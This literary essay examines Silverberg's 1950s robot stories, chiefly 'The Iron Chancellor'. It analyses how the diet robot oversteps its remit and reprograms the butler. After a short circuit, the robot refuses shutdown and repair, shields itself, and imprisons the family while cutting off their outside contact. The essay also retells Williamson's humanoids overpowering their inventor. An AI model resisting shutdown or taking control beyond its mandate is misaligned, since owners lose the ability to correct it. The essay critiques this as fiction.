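# Robert Silverberg's robot and computer stories of the 1950s

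## Silverberg and the science fiction magazines of the 1950s

Robert Silverberg, born in New York in 1935, is an American science fiction writer and editor who began his career in the fiction magazines of the 1950s. Two of his stories from that decade deal with machines that take over work people used to do. In "The Macauley Circuit" (*Fantastic Universe*, August 1956), a technician designs a circuit that lets a machine interpret music without a human and, with small changes, compose it. In "The Iron Chancellor" (*Galaxy*, May 1958), a household robot imprisons a family to keep them on their diet. Silverberg wrote the first story at twenty, as an undergraduate at Columbia University. When the second came out, he was twenty-three, married, and one of the most productive writers in the field.

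### A student in the fiction business

Silverberg (2009) writes in *Other Spaces, Other Times*, a collection of his autobiographical essays, that he began submitting work to magazines at about thirteen. He sold almost nothing until 1953 and early 1954, when he placed an article about science fiction fans for $30, a short story called "Gorgon Planet" for $12.60, and a novel for young readers, *Revolt on Alpha C*. These sales got him an agent, Scott Meredith, but Meredith's first two sales for him came eight months apart and brought in $40.50 in total. Several more ambitious stories did not sell. Silverberg concluded that to live by fiction, he would do better to write formula stories fast than to labour over individual ones.

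Silverberg wrote "The Macauley Circuit" in June 1955. The better-paying magazines rejected it, and early in 1956 Leo Margulies, the publisher of *Fantastic Universe*, bought it for $40.

By then his prospects had changed, largely because of Randall Garrett, who moved into Silverberg's residence hotel near Columbia in 1955. Garrett, a former chemist about eight years older than Silverberg, had already published about two dozen stories. He knew science and could plot, but he drank and finished little, while Silverberg was disciplined and wrote smoother prose. The two wrote together, and Garrett took Silverberg to meet editors at their offices, on the theory that they bought more readily from people they had met. Silverberg sold five stories in August 1955, nine that December and twenty in July 1956. His ledger for April 1956, in his last semester, shows $779 after commission, when his room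 cost ten dollars a week. He warns that storytellers tidy up the past when they remember it, but he entered each sale in the ledger as he made it, so the money figures do not depend on memory.

SF Encyclopedia's *Silverberg, Robert* counts 49 science fiction stories published in 1956 alone, many of them under pseudonyms. Some, such as Calvin M. Knox and Ivar Jorgenson, were his own. "Robert Randall" covered work with Garrett, and "Alexander Blade" was a house name, which a publisher owned and lent to several writers. Pseudonyms let a magazine run several of his stories in one issue. The bibliography in Silverberg's memoir lists four stories by him, alone or with Garrett, in the August 1956 issue of *Amazing Stories*, each under a different byline, and another four in that month's *Fantastic*, also under four bylines. "The Macauley Circuit", published under his own name, was one of at least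 eleven Silverberg stories with that cover date.

In September 1956 the World Science Fiction Convention voted Silverberg a Hugo, the field's best-known award, as the most promising new writer. He beat Harlan Ellison, who had published very little, and Frank Herbert, later the author of *Dune*.

### What the editors bought

Most of these magazines paid a cent or two a word when they bought a story, which was then usually forgotten. A writer who wanted an income therefore had to sell many stories and know what each editor needed. Silverberg recalls that if an issue about to go to press lacked a 7,500-word story of alien conquest, the editor could phone him and have one in three days. Sometimes he wrote a story to fit existing artwork, as he did with "Guardian of the Crystal Gate", written for a cover painting that *Fantastic* already had.

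Editors had strong tastes, which writers studied. John W. Campbell of *Astounding* was absorbed in psychic powers, so in March 1956 Silverberg brought him a fourteen-page story about a prospector who finds uranium with a dowsing rod. Campbell read it while Silverberg waited and said something was wrong with the ending. He passed it across the desk to a veteran writer, Will F. Jenkins, who traced the problem to page twelve and suggested a fix. Silverberg typed the new paragraphs on the secretary's typewriter, and ten minutes later Campbell bought the story for $120.

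Endings mattered in stories this short, which had room for one idea and a final twist. For several years Silverberg could not sell "Road to Nightfall", a story about cannibalism in a ruined New York. He thinks editors objected less to the cannibalism than to the hero's moral collapse on the last pages, since most of them preferred a hero who triumphs.

*Galaxy* was one of the leading magazines, and its editor, Horace L. Gold, liked light, slick science fiction. Silverberg had been attempting it since at least 1955, when he wrote "Yokel with Portfolio", probably with Gold or Anthony Boucher of *Fantasy & Science Fiction* in mind. His agent thought the story wasn't good enough for either and sent it to a lower-paying market. Three years later Silverberg was writing this kind of story well enough for *Galaxy*. The May issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* (1958) lists "The Iron Chancellor" as a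 novelet, a length between a short story and a novella, which gave him room to portray a whole household.

Silverberg writes that Gold swore at him for ruining a potentially important talent, but went on buying his "artfully aimed Galaxy-type potboilers all the same". Other writers were also uneasy, and saw him as "some sort of berserk robot" that would fill every page of every magazine.

The publisher's description on Hoopla's *The Iron Chancellor* (2011), an e-book listing, gives a warmer version, in which Gold was entranced by the young man's precocity and angry at his readiness to settle for output, but thought this story a strong one. The same description wrongly calls it Silverberg's second contribution to *Galaxy*, after "Blaze of Glory" in 1956. Author Wars' *Double Dare* page, part of an online index of science fiction publications, lists "Double Dare" in the November 1956 issue,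 and Author Wars' *Blaze of Glory* page lists the other story in August 1957, so "The Iron Chancellor" was at least his third. The description also gives his age as twenty-two when it appeared, a year too young. These errors are reason for some caution about its report of Gold's opinion of the story. Gold's choice of "Double Dare" for *The Fifth Galaxy Reader*, his 1961 anthology from the magazine, is a firmer sign of his regard for Silverberg.

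The market that had made Silverberg's career possible shrank in late 1958, when changes in magazine distribution put most of his regular buyers out of business. The remaining magazines became choosier. He moved to other kinds of magazine writing, with titles like "I Was a Tangier Smuggler", and in 1959 wrote more than a million words, little of it science fiction.

### Robots and electronic brains

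The word "robot" came into English from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots are workers manufactured from a flesh-like material. By the 1950s, magazine readers generally took a robot to be a metal machine that moved and acted by itself, and used "android" for an artificial person who could pass for human. The fear that such servants will escape human control is much older than the word. A short history of the theme from Aberystwyth University cites the medieval legend of the Golem of Prague, which runs amok, and Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". It also quotes Isaac Asimov, the best-known writer of robot stories, as saying that a machine becomes frightening in exact proportion as human control decreases.

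Asimov had tried to write a different kind of robot story, about machines with engineered safeguards. He set these out in "Runaround" (1942) as the Three Laws of Robotics, which their makers build into every robot:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

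A higher law always overrides a lower one, so a robot will refuse an order to hurt someone but will walk into a furnace if told to. The wording leaves open what counts as harm and who decides, and Asimov based many of his plots on such gaps. The clause about failing to act is the most troublesome because it gives a robot grounds to override a person's wishes for that person's own good.

An "electronic brain" was a stationary computer that worked on what its operators fed in. Silverberg recalls that in 1955 computers were still considered experimental technology and were usually called either "electronic brains" or "thinking machines". Magazine readers knew both terms. *Fantastic Universe* ran a story by Jones (1956), *The Thinking Machine*, in the issue before "The Macauley Circuit". A year later, readers of *Galaxy Science Fiction* (1957) could order a GENIAC, a kit of more than 400 parts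 that came with a book called *How to Construct Electrical Brains At Home*. The machine in "The Iron Chancellor" is a robot, but the music machine in "The Macauley Circuit" is an electronic brain in this sense, because it covers a wall and runs on taped instructions.

Judging by their titles, few of the hundreds of stories Silverberg published in these years were about machines. The titles more often mention aliens, planets or revenge. "Revolt of the Synthetics" (*Fantastic*, August 1956), published under a Burke pseudonym, and "The Android Kill" (*Imaginative Tales*, November 1957), published as by Alexander Blade, also sound related, though they suggest artificial people rather than machinery. Titles in pulp magazines were a poor guide to the stories' contents.

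### Reprints and introductions

In 1956 the writer Lester del Rey told Silverberg that writing hastily was a mistake even financially, because a hasty story earned its cent or two a word once, while a careful one went on earning from anthologies. Silverberg agreed but said he preferred the immediate dollar. "The Iron Chancellor" turned out to be the kind of story del Rey meant. Author Wars' *The Iron Chancellor* lists it in two of Silverberg's own collections, *Needle in a Timestack* (1966) and *The Cube Root of Uncertainty* (1970). In 1973 the broadcaster NBC chose it for an attempt to revive *X Minus One*, a 1950s radio series that had drawn most of its plays from *Galaxy*. The revival failed, according to SF Encyclopedia's *X Minus One*. A revised text appeared as "The Weight Watcher" in a 1977 Reader's Digest anthology. The same Author Wars page also lists the story in *The Science Fiction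 Weight-Loss Book*, *Hunger for Horror* and *Machines That Kill*, so anthologists could evidently use it as a joke about dieting or as a horror story.

Silverberg reprinted both stories in anthologies he edited. "The Macauley Circuit" went into *Men and Machines*, a collection of ten stories. The acknowledgements in Silverberg (1968) list a new copyright for it as a "revised version", so the text differs slightly from the one published in *Fantastic Universe* in 1956. The last story in the book is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which had impressed Silverberg as a boy.

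His introduction starts with the first ancestor who picked up a rock to throw at an animal or crack a nut. Machines have grown more complex since then, he writes, but their purpose is still to serve people. He asks his authors whether machines really do this, and raises two worries. One is that cars, telephones and elevators may have made life so soft and easy that something essential goes out of it. The other is that as machines become more able, they may cross the line between the unliving and the living, replace people and leave them with nothing to do.

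Silverberg takes neither side. He thinks people both love and hate their machines, and he is amused by the writer who attacks the machine age on an electric typewriter in an air-conditioned room. He says he intends no sermons, but he believes people have only begun to cope with the problems machines bring. He returns to dependence on machines in his note to the opening story, George O. Smith's "Counter Foil", which is about a breakdown in a transport system. There he recalls the evening in November 1965 when a trivial technical fault cut off power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States. Such a failure is a more ordinary danger than robots succeeding humans, and it can happen without intelligent machines.

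*Beyond Control* (Silverberg, 1972), a later anthology, reprinted "The Iron Chancellor" with six stories by other writers. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", automatic factories go on producing goods after a war, and the survivors cannot stop them. Asimov's "The Dead Past" is about an invention that its discoverers cannot take back once the plans are out. The anthology's theme is loss of control, and not only over robots. These stories and Silverberg's all feature a device that does what it was designed to do, for people who can no longer control it.

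### What critics made of the early work

Critics usually judge Silverberg's fiction before 1959 to be skilful but think he wrote too much of it. SF Encyclopedia describes his output in these years as prodigious but "somewhat mechanical". It describes a group of the early novels as competent and routine, though with a certain reserve in their handling of space adventure that looks significant in hindsight. Critics generally date his major work from about 1967.

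Silverberg has been harsher, calling most of what he had published by the time of the Hugo "carefully-carpentered but mediocre" and much of it "wholly opportunistic trash". The encyclopedia's entry attributes the award to the obvious quality of the stories, while he attributes it to their being everywhere. His explanation is hard to dismiss, given eleven stories in a single month, but he was judging his early work after writing much better books. After a party in 1957 with writers who tried to publish only their best, he went home in "an abyss of self-contempt". Whenever he felt that way, he put the hackwork aside for a while and wrote something he could respect. He considers a good many of his stories from the late 1950s decent, but none of them a masterpiece.

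His later collections roughly separate his pulp adventures from the stories he wanted to preserve. *In the Beginning* collects pulp adventures, including "The Android Kill". *To Be Continued*, which covers 1953 to 1958, opens a series for the stories he wants on what Hachette's *To Be Continued* (2011) page calls "the permanent shelf". The two books share no stories, according to Fantasy Literature's review of *The Collected Stories of Robert Silverberg Volume One*. From his enormous output in those years, he chose 24 stories for *To Be Continued*, including "The Macauley Circuit" and "The Iron Chancellor".

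## "The Iron Chancellor": what the family asked for and what the robot did

Sam Carmichael, an executive in a wealthy suburb around 2061, buys a discounted roboservitor, a robot that cooks and manages its owners' diets, because he, his wife Ethel and their teenage children Myra and Joey are all plump. He gives it the weights they want to reach, and it enforces the diet so strictly that Joey nicknames it Bismarck, after the German statesman known as the Iron Chancellor. On the third evening Carmichael decides to ease the diet. Joey opens the robot's chest to reprogram it, drops a wrench inside and causes a short circuit that destroys the obedience filters, the parts that make the robot follow its owner's orders. The robot then seals the house and keeps the family inside on toast, salad, steak and peas. Six days later Carmichael reaches his target weight, but the robot has no record of a target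 and continues the diet. Robinson, the repairman, drops in by chance and disables the robot, then switches it back on because the fault fascinates him. It traps him too, and Carmichael, who no longer cares, offers him the guest bedroom.

### A table of weights

When Robinson delivers the robot, he explains that the owner only has to tape in each person's present and desired weight. The robot "takes care of the rest", computing calories, adjusting menus "and everything else". That evening Carmichael draws up a table of weights for the family to reach in three months, and Joey feeds the figures into the robot's programming bank. The last column below, which is not from the story, estimates how many calories below their daily needs each person would have to eat, using the rough rule of 3,500 calories per pound of body weight.

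| | Present weight (lb) | Target (lb) | Loss (lb) | Daily shortfall needed (calories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 192 | 180 | 12 | 470 |
| Ethel | 145 | 125 | 20 | 780 |
| Myra | 139 | 120 | 19 | 740 |
| Joey | 189 | 175 | 14 | 540 |

These figures leave out most of what Carmichael wants. He finds dieting a nuisance and has never stuck to a diet for long. He wants to get slim without effort while a machine does the calculating and the cooking. He also likes soft-boiled eggs every morning, a Martini when he comes home and a brandy after dinner, and he has not thought about which he would give up. The robot's only question about the table is whether the schedule should take effect immediately, and Carmichael tells it to start at breakfast.

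### Three days in working order

Breakfast is one slice of toast, with the butter already measured out, and black coffee. Carmichael asks whether the robot failed to find cream and sugar in the old cook's recipe bank. The robot answers that it found them, but that he must learn to do without them if he wishes to lose weight. There are no eggs on Mondays, Wednesdays or Fridays. Joey eats his cereal dry, with a full glass of milk beside it, because the robot has told him he won't get another if he pours this one over the cereal.

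All of this is within the job of a cook managing a diet, but the robot soon goes further. As Carmichael leaves for work, it hands him a printed lunch menu, because his lunch is the only family meal it cannot supervise. That evening he finds no Martini waiting. The robot has altered the circuits of Clyde, the family's robot butler, and now allows Carmichael cocktails only on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. After dinner, when he gives in to Joey's plea for lemon pie, the robot appears between the family and the kitchen and tells him that its calculations are very precise, and he drops the idea. By the third day it has taken over the shopping from Ethel and filled the larder with wheat germ, protein bread and other low-calorie food.

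The robot overreaches: to carry out its task, it takes control of matters its owners never gave it. It has a reason for each step, since a cook cannot keep a man to a calorie limit if the butler serves him gin at a hundred calories an ounce or his wife fills the house with pie. Robinson's "everything else" could even cover the shopping, but it can hardly cover reprogramming Clyde, Carmichael's robot butler of almost twenty years. The robot's excuse is that Clyde insisted on making the drink, so it was "forced" to adjust his programming. It did not ask Carmichael, although he was due home that evening.

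Carmichael tries to overrule the change by directly ordering Clyde to mix a Martini. Clyde staggers, loses his balance, clutches at his chest panel and begins to sag. Carmichael hurriedly withdraws the order, and Clyde explains that it set up a "first-level conflict" and nearly burned him out. Silverberg does not explain the term, but the scene suggests how it works. The new prohibition, installed by another household machine, forbids Clyde to serve the drink, while his owner's order requires it. Both seem to have the same rank, so Clyde can neither obey nor refuse. Asimov, by contrast, ranked his Three Laws of Robotics so that one command would normally give way to another. The prohibition also holds because Carmichael is fond of Clyde and will not destroy him for a drink.

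While the robot is in working order, nobody in the family tells it to serve more food. Carmichael only hints at breakfast that he would like cream and complains in the kitchen that he is hungry. The robot follows the orders they do give it. On the third evening, it goes to the basement when Carmichael sends it there and returns when he summons it. When he announces that he means to change its program, it pleads with him to reconsider but stands still while Joey opens its chest. For three days, then, the family could have closed part of the gap between what they asked for and what they wanted by speaking plainly.

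### The arithmetic of the diet

The robot's menus can be checked only roughly against the table, because Silverberg gives a calorie figure for just one meal, the 700-calorie dinner on the third night. A slice of lightly buttered toast has perhaps 100 calories, and Carmichael's printed lunch menu of fruit juice, lettuce and tomato salad, one hard-boiled egg and black coffee perhaps 200. His day therefore comes to about 1,000 calories. If an office worker of his size burns 2,500, he is eating 1,500 fewer than he burns, about three times the shortfall his target requires. At that rate he would reach 180 pounds in four weeks instead of three months. If he burns only 2,200, the shortfall is still two and a half times what the target requires.

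Carmichael's own plan would have allowed him about 2,000 calories a day, twice what he got. The extra 1,000 or so would have covered his eggs, the cream and sugar, a Martini and a slice of the pie.

The 3,500-calorie rule is approximate. Manore (2015), in *Weight Management for Athletes and Active Individuals*, traces it to a paper that Wishnofsky published in 1958, the year of the story. The rule treats weight loss as steady, but a lighter body burns less, so the loss slows. The rule also assumes that the lost weight is always three quarters fat, which *Testing a proposed mathematical model of weight loss in women* lists among its inaccuracies. In one study that Manore cites, dieters lost a pound for about every 2,200 calories in the first four weeks, and the figure approached 3,500 only by six months. On that evidence, Carmichael needed to cut even less at the start.

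A newer model from the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, predicts slower weight loss than the rule does. Manore applies it to a 242-pound college rower who, like Carmichael, wants to lose 12 pounds, and who eats 500 calories a day less than before. The rule predicts he will need 84 days, and the model predicts 95 to 105. Neither correction brings the necessary cut anywhere near 1,500 calories.

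Carmichael's target was also ordinary. Dietary guidelines commonly suggest a shortfall of 500 to 750 calories a day, according to *Is the calorie concept a real solution to the obesity epidemic?*. In another study in Manore's review, sedentary, overweight people who ate a quarter less for three months lost 6 kilograms (about 13 pounds), almost exactly what Carmichael had in mind.

The result differs for the rest of the family. Ethel weighed 145 pounds and wanted to lose 20. If she burns 1,900 calories a day, losing that much in three months would leave her only about 1,100, so a diet like her husband's would be close to what she had asked for. Myra's case is similar. Some of the harshness therefore came from the targets themselves, and an owner who had done the arithmetic might have chosen six months instead. Joey is six foot one and still growing, and probably burns more than anyone else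 in the house. His breakfast is larger than the others', but if his lunch was like his father's, he was getting perhaps half of what his target allowed. Silverberg does not say what lunches were served at home, so these comparisons are less exact than the one for Carmichael.

The bathroom scale readings are less useful as evidence. Carmichael loses a little over 12 pounds in about nine days, one of which included a six-course restaurant lunch. By the rule, he would need a deficit of about 4,800 calories a day, nearly twice what he burns, so even eating nothing would not have been enough. Dieters lose a good deal of water at first, but Silverberg probably just wanted Carmichael to reach the target quickly.

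### Whether the robot is right

The story can be read as a joke on the family, in which the robot is right and they are merely weak-willed. The line above the story in *Galaxy* invites people who can't control their appetites to put the problem "in the firm hands" of the robot. Carmichael bought the robot because he could not trust himself, and such a device is useless if it gives way whenever he is hungry. He forbids Joey the pie, saying he hasn't spent three thousand credits for his son to cheat, and moments later decides to have some himself. On the third day he throws away his lunch menu and goes out for six courses and cocktails. The robot sensibly warns him that the first days of a diet are the hardest, and it never hides what it is doing.

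This reading explains why the early scenes are funny, and it fits Carmichael fairly well, but it fits his son Joey less well. Carmichael bought the robot without consulting the family, and Joey looked sour when he heard it would take charge of their dieting. Joey's body mass index, a measure of weight for height, works out to about 25, where doctors begin to call an adult overweight. Manore, writing about athletes, calls the growing years the worst time to combine severe dieting with hard exercise.

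The robot also put Carmichael on too strict a diet. A firm helper would have held him to 2,000 calories, but the robot gave him 1,000. He might have cheated on a milder diet too, but his failure on this one is poor evidence of a weak will. The diet is also hard to defend on health grounds. Manore describes active soldiers who ate 40 percent less than they needed for thirty days, and more than half of the weight they lost was lean tissue, which includes muscle. Carmichael's cut was closer to 60 percent. He was fatter and less active than the soldiers, so he might have kept more muscle, but Manore advises against severe restriction in any case and recommends a cut of 500 to 700 calories for people who exercise.

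People who bind themselves in advance usually keep some way of changing their minds, and Carmichael said on the first evening that the family could always readjust the programming. By the time he decides to do so, he is hungry, but he also knows what the diet is like, which he did not when he wrote the table. Open Road Media, which sells the story as an e-book, describes the robot as assuming "totalitarian control" of the household. That description fits the period after the house is sealed better than the first three days, when the robot is a bully but its owner can still send it to the basement.

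### The missing stopping point

Six days into the imprisonment, Carmichael steps on the scale, sees that he weighs 180 pounds and runs downstairs in triumph. The robot scans him and reports 179 pounds 11 ounces. It then tells him that it has a record of an order to reduce his weight, but the tape specifies no "terminus ad quem", Latin for "end point". Without one, it will go on thinning him indefinitely. Carmichael predicts that he will weigh 170 pounds next month, then 160, and finally about 88.

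The Carmichaels specified how much weight they wanted to lose. Silverberg prints all four targets and shows Joey entering them, so this is not a story about a careless wish, though it can look like one out of context. Joey suggests that the short circuit erased the targets from the tape, but he is only guessing, and he is not a neutral witness, since he typed in the figures and dropped the wrench. Robinson later finds the obedience filters shorted out and the "purpose-nodes" fused together, but does not mention the tape.

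Other details support Joey. The robot had promised cocktails three days a week, and toast and coffee for breakfast only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. During the imprisonment it serves toast and coffee every day and keeps the bar shut, although any six days in a row include at least two cocktail days. It seems to have lost these exceptions along with the targets. The robot may instead be punishing Carmichael for his lunch, since it had warned that it would make up for forbidden food at later meals, but that wouldn't explain why it has no record of a target. Most likely, the family set a limit and the robot lost it.

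The menus, by contrast, were too small even while the robot was working perfectly, and nothing in the table ruled that out. A man who reaches 180 pounds in four weeks has met a three-month deadline two months early. Carmichael wrote down only a weight and a date, though he presumably meant the three months to set a comfortable pace.

The robot might not have freed the family even if its target had stayed intact. Carmichael says that he is finished with the robot "as long as I don't gain any more weight". The robot had already locked the doors because it did not trust its owners with food, and it could have taken that condition as a reason to keep them locked.

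### Harm without a fault

The disaster can easily be blamed on the robot's short circuit. Two years after the story, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar failure in which nothing breaks. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nobody thought to give the factory a stopping point, so it is a clearer example of a careless wish than the robot is.

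Wiener compares such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener writes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain that they have given it the goal they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning applies to the Carmichaels' table, which listed their target weights but left out how they wanted to live while reaching them.

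Wiener's explanation of the danger fits the Carmichaels less well. He worries mainly about speed, because a fast machine may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. He contrasts paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Wiener's factory owner is like the patient with ataxia, since he could stop the machines but does not know that he should. The Carmichaels know from the first breakfast that something is wrong, and for three days they can still act. After the short circuit they are more like the paralysed patient, because they still know something is wrong but can do nothing about it.

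In the same year, Silverberg wrote "Ozymandias", a story about a robot without a fault. It appeared under a pseudonym in the November 1958 issue of *Infinity* (Jorgenson, 1958), and *The Collected Stories Volume 1* places it directly after "The Iron Chancellor". An American expedition funded mostly by the military lands on a planet that has been dead for a million years. Its archaeologists find a robot buried to its knees in sand. The Thaiquens built it as a guide to their cities, which have since crumbled away. The robot learns some English overnight from the archaeologists' conversation, and the next day it leads them around the empty desert, describing temples and dynasties.

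The archaeologists keep the robot secret from the commander, Colonel Mattern, but he tracks it down and questions it. The robot knows every detail of the Thaiquens' weapons, one of which wiped out all life on the planet, and it describes them to Mattern as readily as it described the temples to the archaeologists. Mattern seals the robot in the ship and orders an immediate return to Earth, where the United States is in an arms race with the other hemisphere.

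The robot informs whoever comes by, as its makers built it to do. They apparently set no limit on what it should tell or to whom, and they are no longer there to add one. Its obedience protects no one, because it gives Mattern what he asks for. He will also put the knowledge to use, so the danger comes from him as much as from the robot. The leader of the archaeologists, trying to keep the robot away from the soldiers, objects that they might short-circuit its memory, which would have removed the danger. The story ends before the ship leaves, with the narrator dreading what scientists on Earth will learn from the robot.

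## "The Iron Chancellor": a robot that will not be switched off

Until the short circuit, the robot argues against being reprogrammed, saying that extra weight harms every vital organ, but it lets Joey open its chest. Moments after he drops the wrench, it slams its chest plates shut and announces that there will be no more meddling with its tapes. It wants the diet to continue uninterrupted both before and after the short circuit, but it can refuse to be reprogrammed only afterward.

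Besides destroying the obedience filters, the accident fused the "purpose-nodes", which seems to have exaggerated the robot's sense of its function. It takes both faults to explain what follows. Even a fanatical robot would have gone to the basement when Carmichael sent it there if its filters had been working, and without the damage to its purpose-nodes, a disobedient robot might have had no strong reason to keep anybody in the house.

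### Closing the exits

The robot first cuts the family off from Robinson, who could repair it. It takes his card out of Carmichael's hand, tears it up and pushes the pieces into a disposal unit. When Joey says he will fetch the police, it blocks the door and reverses the privacy field, a force barrier around the house, so that the family cannot leave. It rips out the telephone, then darkens the windows and breaks off their control so that the family cannot signal to a passer-by. Finally, when Joey is halfway through a procedure in the instruction manual, the robot takes the manual from him and destroys it.

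Overnight the robot puts force fields around the kitchen and the bar to enforce the diet, and another around the controls of the privacy field so that no one can switch it off and leave. It also builds a microwave transmitter using Joey's reference books. Clyde, the butler, reluctantly gives it the number of Carmichael's firm. The next day Myra says hopefully that the office may send a rescue party after three or four days, and the robot calls from the kitchen that there is no danger of that. It has told the firm that Carmichael is resigning. It has also told his bank to handle his taxes and investments, so no unpaid bill will bring anyone to the door, and it has sealed off the equipment in the basement so that only it can contact the outside world.

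In its first three days, the robot overreached in order to control food and drink. The diet does not require Carmichael to give up his career, but his absence from work might eventually attract a visitor, who might call a repairman. The robot therefore now has a reason to manage his job as well as his meals. Much of its new overreach protects its own position, and affects the diet only by keeping the robot in control.

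On the third day of their imprisonment, the family discovers the robot's last defence, a force-screen it has put around its own body. Carmichael distracts the robot with a nonsense question about "defannising the poozlestan" and grabs its arms while Joey reaches for the stud that opens its chest, but their hands slide off.

The house is isolated and self-sufficient, which makes it easier for the robot to keep the family inside. Carmichael chose the neighbourhood because people there leave one another alone, and in seven years the neighbours, four hundred feet away, have called about twice. The house has its own power plant and enough frozen food for at least a decade. Ethel wishes they had an iceman or an oilman, as older houses did, because he would come inside and might know how to turn the field off. The field still lets people in from outside, but the robot can leave it that way because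 nobody is likely to come.

### "I cannot serve you if I am shut off"

Carmichael's first response to the loss of the card is to order the robot to shut itself off at once. It apologises and replies, "I cannot serve you if I am shut off." The reply sounds reasonable because it leaves most of the argument out. In full, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. A robot that is off does no work.
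2. This robot's job is to serve Carmichael.
3. Serving him means keeping him on his diet.
4. It should go on serving him even when he tells it to stop.
5. Therefore it should not shut itself off.

The first premise is true, and so is the second, since Carmichael bought the robot for that purpose. In the third, the meaning of "serve" changes. A servant normally does what his employer asks, and the robot still has a servant's manners, calling Carmichael "sir" and asking how it may serve him. But the next morning it tells him that its function is to supervise his diet, and that if he will not obey willingly, it must make him obey for his own good. In this sense of "serve", supervising him counts as serving him, even if the robot has to lock him up to do it.

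The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which the robot never mentions. Carmichael immediately rejects it, saying that he does not want the robot to serve him. An hour earlier, the robot would have had to accept his objection, because its obedience filters still put his orders above its opinion of what was good for him.

The argument also fails when Carmichael next gives a milder order, to stay still until he can telephone the repairman. A robot that is off for one evening can serve for years afterwards, so it needs another reason to refuse. It says that further changes to its circuits would be "detrimental to the Carmichael family". A repaired robot would serve Carmichael perfectly well and might let him have lemon pie, so the robot is now objecting to coming back with different instructions.

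This second reason has some merit. Joey has just shown that an amateur can do serious damage with a small wrench, and an owner may well replace a sensible program with a bad one. But Robinson is not an amateur, and a robot worried about damage to its circuits would want him there as soon as possible.

### Gentleness and the Three Laws

After defeating the attack, the robot picks up Carmichael in one arm and Joey in the other, carries them gently across the room and sets them down on the couch. It asks them not to try again, because it might hurt them in a struggle. It is seven feet tall and weighs three hundred pounds, so it could easily have hurt them this time. It keeps talking about the family's good, and Carmichael thinks the worst part is how sincere it sounds.

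Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics rank preventing harm above obedience and obedience above self-preservation, so they do not clearly condemn the robot's refusal to shut down. The robot believes that extra weight harms its owners, and the First Law forbids it to let people come to harm. It could therefore put enforcing the diet above an order to shut down, which falls under the Second Law. This would exaggerate the danger to a man who wants to lose twelve pounds, but the Laws do not specify how much harm justifies ignoring an order. The Laws could also allow its force-screen, because a robot may protect itself when no higher law forbids it.

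The robot has a much weaker defence for the harm it causes. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injuries and lies to people to spare them. By that standard, Myra's sobbing and Ethel's near-hysteria should have made Silverberg's robot reconsider on the first day. Even if only bodily harm counts, a diet with no stopping point eventually breaks the First Law because it ends in starvation. The robot takes care not to bruise anyone but does not seem to regard hunger as an injury.

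Silverberg never says his robots have a rule against harming people. He mentions only the obedience filters, which correspond roughly to Asimov's Second Law. Whatever makes the robot gentle must be separate from those filters, because the robot stays gentle after the short circuit.

### The repairman's experiment

Robinson happens to be nearby on the sixth day and stops in to see how the new robot is doing. The bell is out of order and nobody answers, so he opens the front door and walks in. He uses a small tool called a force-field damper to turn off the privacy field and then to freeze the robot. He does in minutes what the family had failed to do in six days, which seems to justify Carmichael's regret that he had not called an expert in the first place.

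Then Robinson looks inside the chest and forgets why he is there. He has never seen such a fault, and he calls it a breakthrough that could let engineers build "self-willed robots". Ethel says the family already knows what that means. Robinson wonders aloud whether a feedback loop is really negative, and would like to see it with the power on. Five voices, including Clyde's, shout "No!" as he squeezes the trigger. In a tenth of a second the robot has taken his tools and restored the field. It crushes the damper, finds a spare in the toolbox and destroys that too.

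His question is sensible. Negative feedback pushes a system back towards a set value, as a thermostat does with a room, while positive feedback drives it further in the direction it is already going. But Carmichael had just told him that the robot was starving them, which was a strong hint about how it behaved with the power on. Although Robinson knows far more about robots in general, the family knows this one better, and he does not treat what they tell him as evidence.

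He also has interests of his own. When he hears their story, he is first dismayed that there will be an investigation and then excited about the science. He was not cautious when he delivered the robot either, telling Carmichael that it was no trouble to handle and that the thick manual was "just part of the trimming".

A careful engineer could have satisfied the same curiosity by sending the family outside and moving the robot to a workshop. The field is down between the two squeezes of the trigger, and everyone could walk out the front door. Instead, Carmichael sits down and thinks about potatoes and Martinis. He trusts that the expert has finished the job, as he had trusted the robot to manage the diet.

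### Earlier machines that took charge

Other writers had already imagined machines that imprison people by looking after them. The closest forerunner of "The Iron Chancellor" is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed it under a warning that to serve mankind was good but "to protect—was to destroy". Moskowitz (1966) reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time* as an example of "modern" science fiction, which paid more attention to how people would live with new technology.

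Williamson's humanoids are small black robots, all directed by one great brain on the planet Wing IV. Under their Prime Directive, they exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They come to the town where Underhill sells a clumsier make of robot, put him out of business and rebuild his house with doors he cannot open. They remove anything that might hurt his family, including his tools, his wife's needles and his son's skates. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. They also take away his wife's sweets, explaining that being even slightly overweight shortens life. Silverberg's robot makes much the same argument to Carmichael.

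The humanoids are in perfect working order. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his own discovery had helped to destroy his planet in a war. Because he no longer trusted people, and because politicians and soldiers wanted his machines for new wars, he designed the central brain so that nobody could alter the Prime Directive. Years later he saw how miserable the humanoids had made everyone and tried to alter it himself. He had barred them from touching him or interfering with him unless he asked, but they overpowered him because this exemption ranked below the Directive.

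In exile, Sledge secretly builds a weapon to destroy the central brain, with Underhill's help. It fails because the humanoids, who knew about the project all along, have already shielded the brain. They let him finish the weapon because they could use it as a source of power. They then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up thinking that whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job. Underhill, terrified, assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

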